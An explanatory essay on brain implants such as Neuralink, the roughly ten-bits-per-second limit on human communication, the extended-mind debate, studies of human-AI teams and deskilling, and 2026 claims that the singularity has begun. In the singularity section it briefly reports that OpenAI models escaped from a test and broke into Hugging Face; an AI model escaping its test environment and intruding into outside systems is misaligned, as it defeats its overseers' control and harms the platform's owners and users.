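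The brain can learn to use crude signals, though. Surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, and many users can follow speech with practice. Artificial vision has a worse record. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, write that after decades of work, everyone with an electrode array in the eye was still legally blind and the main manufacturers had gone out of business. This now seems too harsh, because in a 2025 trial of a newer retinal implant called PRIMA, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before.

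Neuralink wants to bypass the eye and stimulate the brain directly. Its *Clinical Trials* page lists a trial of this approach as "upcoming", and the first recipient was a blind cat called Kaya. A few researchers have combined reading brain signals with stimulating the brain. Live in the Future describes an April 2026 test at the University of Southern California in which an epilepsy patient controlled a robotic exoskeleton worn by someone else, while electrical stimulation gave the patient a sensation of walking.

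### The trials so far

Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed from the neck down in an accident, became Neuralink's first patient on January 28, 2024. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circle of bone from Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex. The device has 1,024 electrodes, 16 on each of its 64 threads.

Within weeks, most of the threads had pulled out of place. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports that around 870 electrodes no longer worked. Yet Neuralink (2024) announced that Arbaugh's cursor control had improved from 4.6 bits per second in his first session to 8.0. The company's software improvements more than made up for the lost electrodes.

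For the second patient, the surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no thread retraction, but Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that most electrodes still weren't working. Both reports can be true, because a thread can stay in place while many of its electrodes pick up nothing useful.

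By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one of them, Nick, passed 10 bits per second within a week, and that participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The goal of a separate trial is to reach 140 words a minute by decoding speech. On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial open to people with ALS. A pivotal trial can support an application to sell the device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the company didn't say how many people would take part or for how long, and that the implant remains unapproved.

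Neuralink's competitors mostly differ in where they put the electrodes. Paradromics, like Neuralink, pushes them into the brain. Medical Design & Development's *Neuralink Rival Paradromics Completes First Human Brain Implant* describes the start of its trial, which the FDA permitted in November 2025. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the brain's surface. According to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*, the film can record and stimulate, and its first human test mapped brain activity in five patients during neurosurgery. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh with 16 electrodes through a vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing puts eight electrodes on the membrane around the brain, and its first patient used them to work a glove that opened and closed his paralyzed hand. The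 less invasive methods generally give a blurrier signal, because each electrode is farther from the neurons and picks up more of them at once.

### What a bit per second measures

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing among eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three such questions are enough to find the right one. Neuralink tests cursor control on a grid, where the participant has to click on whichever square lights up. The usual formula for such a test is

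bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (right clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds,

where N is the number of squares. The formula treats one square as a delete key, which is why it uses N − 1, and each wrong click cancels a right one because the user would have to undo it.

On a 30 by 30 grid, N is 900 and log₂(899) is 9.81. Someone who makes 51 correct clicks and 2 wrong ones in a minute scores 9.81 × 49/60, or 8.0 bits per second, the same as Arbaugh's 2024 result. That score takes less than one correct click a second. Doubling the number of squares would add only about one bit per click, and smaller squares are harder to hit.

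Scores from different tests aren't comparable. According to Tesla North, an ordinary mouse user scores 8 to 10 bits per second on Neuralink's test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the mouse scored about 5 on a different test, and Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, scored less than 0.5.

The calculation is different for language. A letter chosen at random from the 26 in English would carry nearly five bits, but readers can guess most letters from the ones before, so Zheng and Meister use an estimate of about one bit per character. At five characters a word, an expert who types 120 words a minute produces ten characters, or about ten bits, a second. Zimmer (2024) reports that the average in a Finnish study of 168,000 people was 51 words a minute. The table uses the same method for the implants, without deducting for errors.

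| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Finger-typing implant | 22 | 1.8 | Mass General Brigham |
| Neuralink typing, 2026 | 40 | 3.3 | Tesla North |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 | Zimmer |
| Speech implant at home, 2026 | 56 | 4.7 | Particle News |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 | Zheng and Meister |
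| Expert typist | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Neuralink's speech goal | 140 | 11.7 | Tesla North |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13.3 | Zheng and Meister |

The best implants are therefore about as fast as an average typist and less than half as fast as a person talking. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites studies that estimate natural speech carries 39 bits of information per second if one counts the sounds and about 13 if one counts the words.

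Vinge wrote in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from a menu. By the method in the table, that would be 1,200 words a minute, and no implant comes close. But Vinge may have been thinking of ordinary computer text, which uses eight bits for each character. In that case, 100 bits per second is 150 words a minute, the speed of normal speech, and the speech implant manages about 37 bits per second. Either way, his figure was higher than necessary, because a man who could barely make himself understood has had almost two years of conversation at a much lower rate.

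Vinge also guessed that a connection through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second. This was a cautious figure, since Zheng and Meister put the nerve's capacity at up to 100 million. But Vinge saw that using such a connection would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast connection alongside people's existing senses would be harder still, and he was sure that putting a grid of fast receivers in someone's brain would not be enough.

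### The case for merging

Musk argues that people need to become "symbiotic with AI" but communicate too slowly to do so. Computers exchange huge amounts of data, while a person has to type or talk. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said in 2018. In his view, a person with a fast enough connection could think together with an AI and not be left behind.

Arbaugh's implant only moves a cursor. If he asks a chatbot a question, the answer appears on a screen and reaches his brain through his eyes, as it would for anyone else. Vance nonetheless calls Arbaugh the nearest thing to a cyborg and writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain".

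Progress has also been slower than Musk forecast. He said in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the cursor record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come", and mentioned the figure 100. The best result in a 2017 Stanford study was 3.7 bits per second. Arbaugh reached 8.0 in 2024, and Nick had passed 10 by January 2026, so the rate has about tripled in nine years.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a different argument in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He thought the merger had already begun with phones and social media and could continue through electrodes or a close friendship with a chatbot. He expected conflict if humans and a more capable species both wanted to dominate the planet, so he considered a merger probably the best outcome for people. His argument depends on the AI needing its human partner. If it can do everything alone, connecting it to someone's brain doesn't give it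 a reason to consider that person's wishes. Other people could also build an AI that isn't connected to anyone.

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. It plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with ultrasound, which passes through tissue. Co-founder Mikhail Shapiro of Caltech is known for adapting gas-filled proteins that make cells show up on ultrasound. In principle, the company's approach could reach far more of the brain than threads do, without an implant inside it. But the molecules would have to get into the right cells, and ultrasound usually shows changes more slowly than neurons fire. Merge Labs describes the work as a decades-long project.

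### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, think the bandwidth problem is mostly an illusion. They compared many kinds of human activity and found that the information rate was usually around 10 bits per second, whether or not the task involved fast movement.

The paper's best evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In 2023, Tommy Cherry studied a cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in about 7.5 more. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, while barely using his fingers. Memory champions take in information at roughly similar rates. The record for memorizing ones and zeros is 1,467 digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second, and a champion who memorized a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

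If the fingers were the bottleneck, these people would have taken information in much faster than they got it out. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They call his mistake "the Musk illusion". Because a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, they all seem present at once, though only one occurs.

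The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls it contested, and Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading. But Musk wants gains of several orders of magnitude, so a limit of 50 would be nearly as much of a problem for him.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer that the rate would be vastly higher if the calculation included the unconscious signals that keep people upright when they walk or trip, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit.

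The fullest reply is *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that promotes high data rates. Angle points out that a device may have to record far more than the message contains, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a license plate. He also calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, from 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. Someone with a robotic body might reasonably want that much control instead of giving it general commands such as "fetch a beer." These are good reasons to build better implants for paralyzed people, but they don't suggest that implants would make anyone think faster.

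Paradromics' *Think Fast* also reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second. Researchers played tones to sheep, and software worked out from the sheep's brain activity which tones they had heard. This shows that the hardware can record a lot of information, but the sheep were not trying to communicate.

Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a more radical way to increase capacity, in which neurons cultured outside the body would grow into the brain to form the connection. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why recording more may not help people say more. An implant might detect a word that someone considered and rejected, or one they were only reading. A word counts as communication only once the person chooses it, and choosing is no faster than before. Jiang concedes that existing measurements all come from people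 using ordinary bodies, so a faster stream of thought could still exist, though nobody has found one.

A better case for merging would rest on better thinking rather than faster communication. A chess player who chooses among 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits, whether a beginner or a grandmaster, but the grandmaster chooses much better moves. An implant that took part in the thinking before a choice could therefore make someone more intelligent without raising the rate at which they convey information. The brain's internal connections have ample capacity for this. Around 200 million nerve fibers join its two halves, and Zheng and Meister estimate that even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second.

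Nobody knows what signals such a device should send, and Kurzweil's plan for extra neurons in the cloud has the same gap. Skills may be particularly hard to add. Jiang notes that a pianist's brain activity is fitted to that pianist's own hands, muscles and years of practice, so copying it into another brain would not make the second person a pianist.

### Surgery for people who are well

Neuralink reported no serious adverse events among the 21 participants it counted in January, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. This evidently doesn't count Arbaugh's lost electrodes. The group is also small. If the true risk of a serious problem were 13%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 21 people. Any operation that opens the skull can cause bleeding or infection, and threads inserted into the brain displace some tissue.

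The implants also have to last. Arbaugh asked whether Neuralink could remove, repair or replace his, but its medical team preferred to avoid a second brain operation. Paradromics warns that flexible polymer threads like Neuralink's can let in moisture, come apart or break over the years. Paradromics is a competitor, but the concern is reasonable, since no one has had a Neuralink implant for even three years. Implants can also outlast their manufacturers, and some people still have retinal implants made by companies that have closed.

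A person who can't speak may accept all this to communicate at 56 words a minute, but a healthy person already talks at 150, so brain surgery would give them a slower way to communicate. Even a perfect speech implant would mostly let them talk silently, which would sometimes be useful but wouldn't make them more intelligent.

The closest thing to an enhanced mind comes from research on memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, in a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. They then stimulated it with patterns based on each patient's brain activity when they remembered something successfully. The patients did about a third better on memory tests. But many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so the stimulation may have partly repaired a weakness, and the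 experiment can't show whether it would help someone whose memory works well.

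## People who think with AI without an implant

People can also think with a computer through a screen and keyboard. Some computer scientists and philosophers consider this as real a merger of person and machine as an implant would be. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI to see whether it helps.

### Licklider's symbiosis

*Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist Licklider (1960), was an early and influential version of the idea. It compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae can't eat without the tree. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would come to depend on each other just as closely, and that together they would think "as no human brain has ever thought".

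Licklider based the division of work on a small study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked what he did in the hours he counted as thinking, and found that he spent about 85% of that time getting ready to think. Once, he spent several hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He wanted computers to take over this clerical part while people set the goals, formed hypotheses and judged the results. If a machine had done the 85% instantly, he would have finished nearly seven times as fast.

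Licklider distinguished symbiosis from the "humanly extended machine", in which engineers have tried to automate everything and people do only the jobs that proved too hard to automate. He also expected the symbiosis to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

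### Otto's notebook

Licklider's computer was a partner. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a tool can be part of the mind itself. (The two philosophers listed themselves in order of how strongly they believed this, so Andy Clark came first.)

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 0.3 seconds, so players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call rotating a shape with the implant thinking. They asked why rotating it with the button should count differently when the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull.

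In their best-known example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was there even before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. A man with a brain identical to Otto's who had written "51st Street" by mistake would walk to the wrong place, so part of the difference between the two men's beliefs would be in their notebooks.

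Clark and Chalmers also considered the slow connection between Otto and his notebook, which resembles the bandwidth problem that worries Musk. They imagined Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain. As long as Lucy can get the address when she needs it, she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. On this view, something can be part of a mind even if its connection is slow, though a faster one would be convenient.

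### Whether a chatbot qualifies

Four features make the notebook a clear case. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at it easily, he automatically trusts what he reads there, and the information is there because he once accepted it. Clark and Chalmers thought the fourth might be unnecessary. They expected the internet to lack several of these features, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting".

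A chatbot does well on access, since anyone with a phone can usually reach one in seconds. An occasional outage needn't matter, because Inga also can't use her memory while she is asleep. Whether use is constant depends on the person, and the executives in the four-country survey averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

The trust condition is harder to meet. Chatbots' mistakes often sound as confident as their correct answers, so a careful user checks anything important. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, someone who believed every answer would meet the condition better, so the chatbot would be part of their mind only because they used it badly.

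The fourth feature is usually missing too. A chatbot composes answers that the user has never seen, let alone accepted. A program that searches the user's own notes would be much closer to Otto's notebook.

It may also matter who starts the search. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot that looks up passages in 58 of Clark's publications before it answers a question. They concluded that the chatbot's language model didn't have an extended memory, as Otto does, because a separate app ran every search and gave the model the results, whereas Otto decides for himself when to open his notebook. The same reasoning might count against extended memory in a person whose AI agent decides what to look up and when.

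In a 2024 lecture, Chalmers said that as social AI systems become more like agents, "they will decreasingly extend the mind", according to Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers*. An AI agent that plans a whole trip is like a travel agent, and few people think of their travel agent as part of their mind. But Clark and Chalmers allowed in 1998 that a spouse or a secretary might sometimes count as part of someone's mind, so this is a matter of degree.

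Clark is more hopeful about chatbots. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his argument that generative AI can in principle become part of a person's thinking if the person practices "extended cognitive hygiene". This means being as careful about the thinking they hand over to AI as about what they let into their own head. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes further and proposes three conditions: the person and the system must adapt to each other, the system must do the same job as the mental process it replaces, and the two must affect each other's behavior. It does not require trust. A scheduling assistant that learned its user's habits and gradually changed them might meet these conditions.

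### Why the pencil doesn't think

The main objection, made by Adams and Aizawa in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, is that a thing doesn't become part of something just by being closely connected to it. The nerves that make a muscle contract, for example, are connected to the muscle but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa call the mistake of thinking otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. They open the paper by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and they attribute to Clark the answer that it was "coupled to the mathematician".

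Adams and Aizawa think the nature of a process decides whether it is thinking. They propose that thinking must involve states with a meaning of their own. The states of Inga's brain have such a meaning, whereas the address in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed on what the letters stand for.

Clark answered them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. One natural defense is that the thinker is the whole system of mathematician and pencil. The pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4, but neither does any single neuron. This defense still needs a reason to include the pencil in the system but not the chair, which also supports the mathematician's work.

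The objection makes it hard to count a chatbot as part of its user's mind. If a language model's internal states get their meaning only from the people who wrote its training text and read its answers, Adams and Aizawa would rule the model out, as they do a notebook. If those states have a meaning of their own, the model may be thinking, but then it seems more like a second mind than a part of the user's.

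### Chess teams

Chess is a good test of whether such partnerships work, because every game has a result. Vinge proposed tournaments for human-computer teams when programs could already beat almost all human players. He wanted to know how a person could use that power "to get something even better".

Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, tried something similar in 1998. He and Veselin Topalov each used a computer during a match in León, Spain, and drew 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, and he thought the machines had canceled out his advantage in calculation. The match suggests that computers can narrow the gap between two players, but it doesn't show that a player with a computer is better than a computer alone, since neither man played against a computer alone.

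The best evidence for that is a 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess, which allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, although grandmasters with computers had also entered. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books that human-computer teams had dominated even the strongest machines. He thought the amateurs won because they were good at directing their computers.

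They didn't win by knowing more about chess. A player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's lead in rating points. The stronger amateur was rated about 1,685, so without a computer he would have scored about one point in every 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2,500. One tournament is a small sample, but it suggests that choosing well among the moves recommended by several programs was a valuable skill at the time.

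The evidence that people later stopped adding much is less direct. Engines became far stronger than any human player, and freestyle tournaments largely died out, so there are few recent tests of an engine against the same engine with a human partner. The nearest substitute is correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and the main international federation allows engines. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. If some players still saw important things the engines missed, they should win more often. However, a draw may be the correct result when both sides play almost perfectly, in which case even a good human partner has nothing to improve.

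### How a person can make an AI less accurate

Chess teams could have been a special case, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers many tasks. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two partners working alone.

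The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The team beat both by 0.46 when people were stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. With the same setup and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

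A person who conscientiously reviews an AI's answers can make the results less accurate. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes but also overrules 140 of the correct answers, so the team gets 900 + 60 − 140 = 820 right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, even though the person caught most of the mistakes and accepted 84% of the correct answers.

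To avoid doing harm, the person must spoil no more answers than they fix. The table shows how much harder this gets as the AI improves, if the person always catches 60% of its mistakes.

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes in 1,000 answers | Mistakes the person fixes | Correct answers the person can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 25.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

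The type of task also mattered. Teams lost 0.27 when they had to choose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks isn't significant by itself and could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues note that creative work often includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, but in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

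The average is less discouraging than it sounds, because it mostly describes people who receive advice from a machine. The standard is also demanding, because it compares the pair with whichever partner is better alone. A manager would do best to use that partner, but may not know which one it is until somebody has measured both.

### The same experiments with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built a system of AI agents that finds experiments that used generative AI, reads them and adds their results to a running total. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects, and had almost no overlap with the earlier review. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effects,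 because few researchers had tested the AI alone.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits Licklider's plan and is consistent with the 2024 review, in which the three experiments with a planned division of labor showed a small and uncertain gain. But Vaccaro and colleagues call the new result exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments, so some will look important by chance. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

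Because the update includes only peer-reviewed work, many of its results probably come from models at least a year older than those of late 2026. METR's second programming trial used newer tools, but it compared developers with and without AI and didn't test the AI alone.

Two medical trials give an idea of what goes wrong. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access evidently gained little from a model that was better at diagnosing these cases than they were.

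*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested nearly 1,300 members of the British public on descriptions of medical problems. When language models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the same problems with the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people without the models. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't recognize the right suggestion. The models were from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions, which would help the patient, but the improvement would come from the AI doing more of the work.

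### Skills that people stop using

Otto's notebook replaces the memory he has already lost. Most people who use AI can still do the work themselves, but they may get worse at it. *AI as IA* (2025) describes an imaginary man, Theodore, who leaves his moral reasoning to an AI advisor. If the advisor is part of his mind, Theodore can say he still does his own reasoning, but this won't help him when the advisor isn't available.

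The best-known workplace evidence comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they still did without AI.

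A drop of six percentage points is worrying in cancer screening, but loss of skill may not explain all of it. Even with the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved before they had the AI. That would be surprising if only their unaided skill had changed. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier. A trial that randomly assigned only some doctors to use AI would give a clearer answer.

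An MIT study of essay writers got more attention, but its evidence is weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Electrodes on the scalp showed the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

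New Scientist describes such research as evidence that over-reliance on AI while learning "reduces brain connectivity". That phrase could suggest lasting damage, which the MIT study didn't show. Less brain activity during a task may only mean that the task was easier, and people naturally remember less of a text they didn't write. Only 18 people, too few to show much about long-term effects, came back for the last session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it and the unaided writers could use it.

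Larger studies of learning suggest that AI's effect depends on how people use it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, followed nearly a thousand Turkish high school students in mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127% and mostly avoided the harm to exam scores.

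Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review that had a similar but more cautious conclusion. Of the 1,686 papers reviewed, only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

Scientists mostly use AI to get work done rather than to learn. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the sevenfold gain that Licklider's diary implied. The true gain may be lower, since METR's programmers believed that AI was saving them time when it wasn't.

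About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Licklider assigned hypotheses to people and clerical work to machines. AI now seems to help with both, so experiments account for more of the delay.

### Merger, delegation or replacement

Most of these cases look like delegation. A researcher asks a chatbot to summarize a set of papers, as they might ask an assistant. The person's role can shrink greatly without anyone noticing a clear boundary. *Doom Researching* describes a range from researchers who use AI to convert a unit to those who use it to decide which questions matter.

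The bird experiment comes closer to a merger, since the person and the AI together did better than either could alone. It worked because people knew things about birds that the AI didn't, and could tell when to rely on that knowledge. A better AI would leave people fewer gaps to fill. With a system that is right 99% of the time, it is usually safest to accept its answers, as Otto does with his notebook. The system would then fit Clark and Chalmers's conditions better than today's chatbots do, but the person would contribute little beyond the question.

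In chess, where the rules define winning, the human partner has become almost unnecessary. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one has no such rule, so an AI can't settle the choice just by being more accurate. Licklider left such goals to people, though he promised this only for "the early years".

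## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2026, people who run or founded some of the leading AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was about to. They meant different things by the word, and most of them stand to gain if others believe them. Their announcements revived the 1965 argument that a machine good enough at designing machines would start runaway growth in intelligence. Whether this would happen depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

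### Who said what

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on May 19 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in", though "foothills" suggests that the era is still ahead. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he chose "a little bit provocative" terms so that governments and economists would start to prepare. He also said that AI systems weren't yet getting better on their own. So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive.

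Hassabis made a more specific claim, that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, this would take about a decade.

Sam Altman said on a podcast in July, "We’re now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. By December he thought people were only "on the eve of the singularity", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. The two statements are easier to reconcile if he means the gradual change he described in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in which each new ability of AI soon becomes routine. But then no particular event would show whether the singularity had arrived. IT之家's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026) adds his July estimate that AI could automate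 30 to 40% of the work people do now.

The July remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who said this was not a singularity because the models were still trying to complete a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson is right that the break-in proves little, but his standard is unusual, since it would rule out a singularity in which machines design ever better machines while obeying every order.

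Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in July, having said much the same in January. IT之家 quotes his reason, that AI has surpassed people in many ways, but this doesn't establish a singularity, since pocket calculators also surpassed people at arithmetic. *Welcome to the Singularity*, a news item reposted on an internet forum by srmanuel (2026), reports that Musk used the word in November to welcome a new version of Tesla's driving software.

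The fullest case came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who lectured at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said that convincing evidence of it had appeared that year. He quoted Vinge in support, but the passage begins with "greater-than-human intelligence", which Clark's definition leaves out. Clark could therefore be describing the glut of technology that Vinge expected without superhuman minds and didn't count as a singularity.

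Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), their evidence was that the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service had more than doubled and that new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year. These figures may well show that AI makes it easier to start a business, but they are not evidence of superhuman minds.

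All of these speakers have something to sell. Hassabis was closing a product launch, Musk was praising his own company's software, and the Collisons were writing to their investors. 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026) puts Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion. Several of them also ask for limits on what they sell, which is unusual for a seller, but warning that a product is dangerously powerful is also a way of advertising its power.

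### The argument from Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good's 1965 argument is short:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion".

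Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the 20th century. He was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. The gap in the argument is between the third and fourth steps, because each machine could improve on the last by a smaller and smaller margin, and intelligence would then level off.

In 2010, Chalmers used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

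1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive too.

He added "absent defeaters" to each line, meaning that a war, a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent it.

The second premise holds if people produce AI by a method they can extend. Chalmers pointed out that human reproduction isn't such a method, because getting better at sex doesn't lead to more intelligent babies. Training neural networks has been extendible so far, since larger networks with more data have usually done better. For the third premise, Chalmers ruled out the shrinking margins by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

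Chalmers's timetable was also much slower than Altman's or Clark's. He expected AI within centuries, and each later stage within decades of the one before. By his argument, an intelligence explosion could have begun in 2026 only if human-level AI already existed, and Hassabis denies that it does.

### Two exponents

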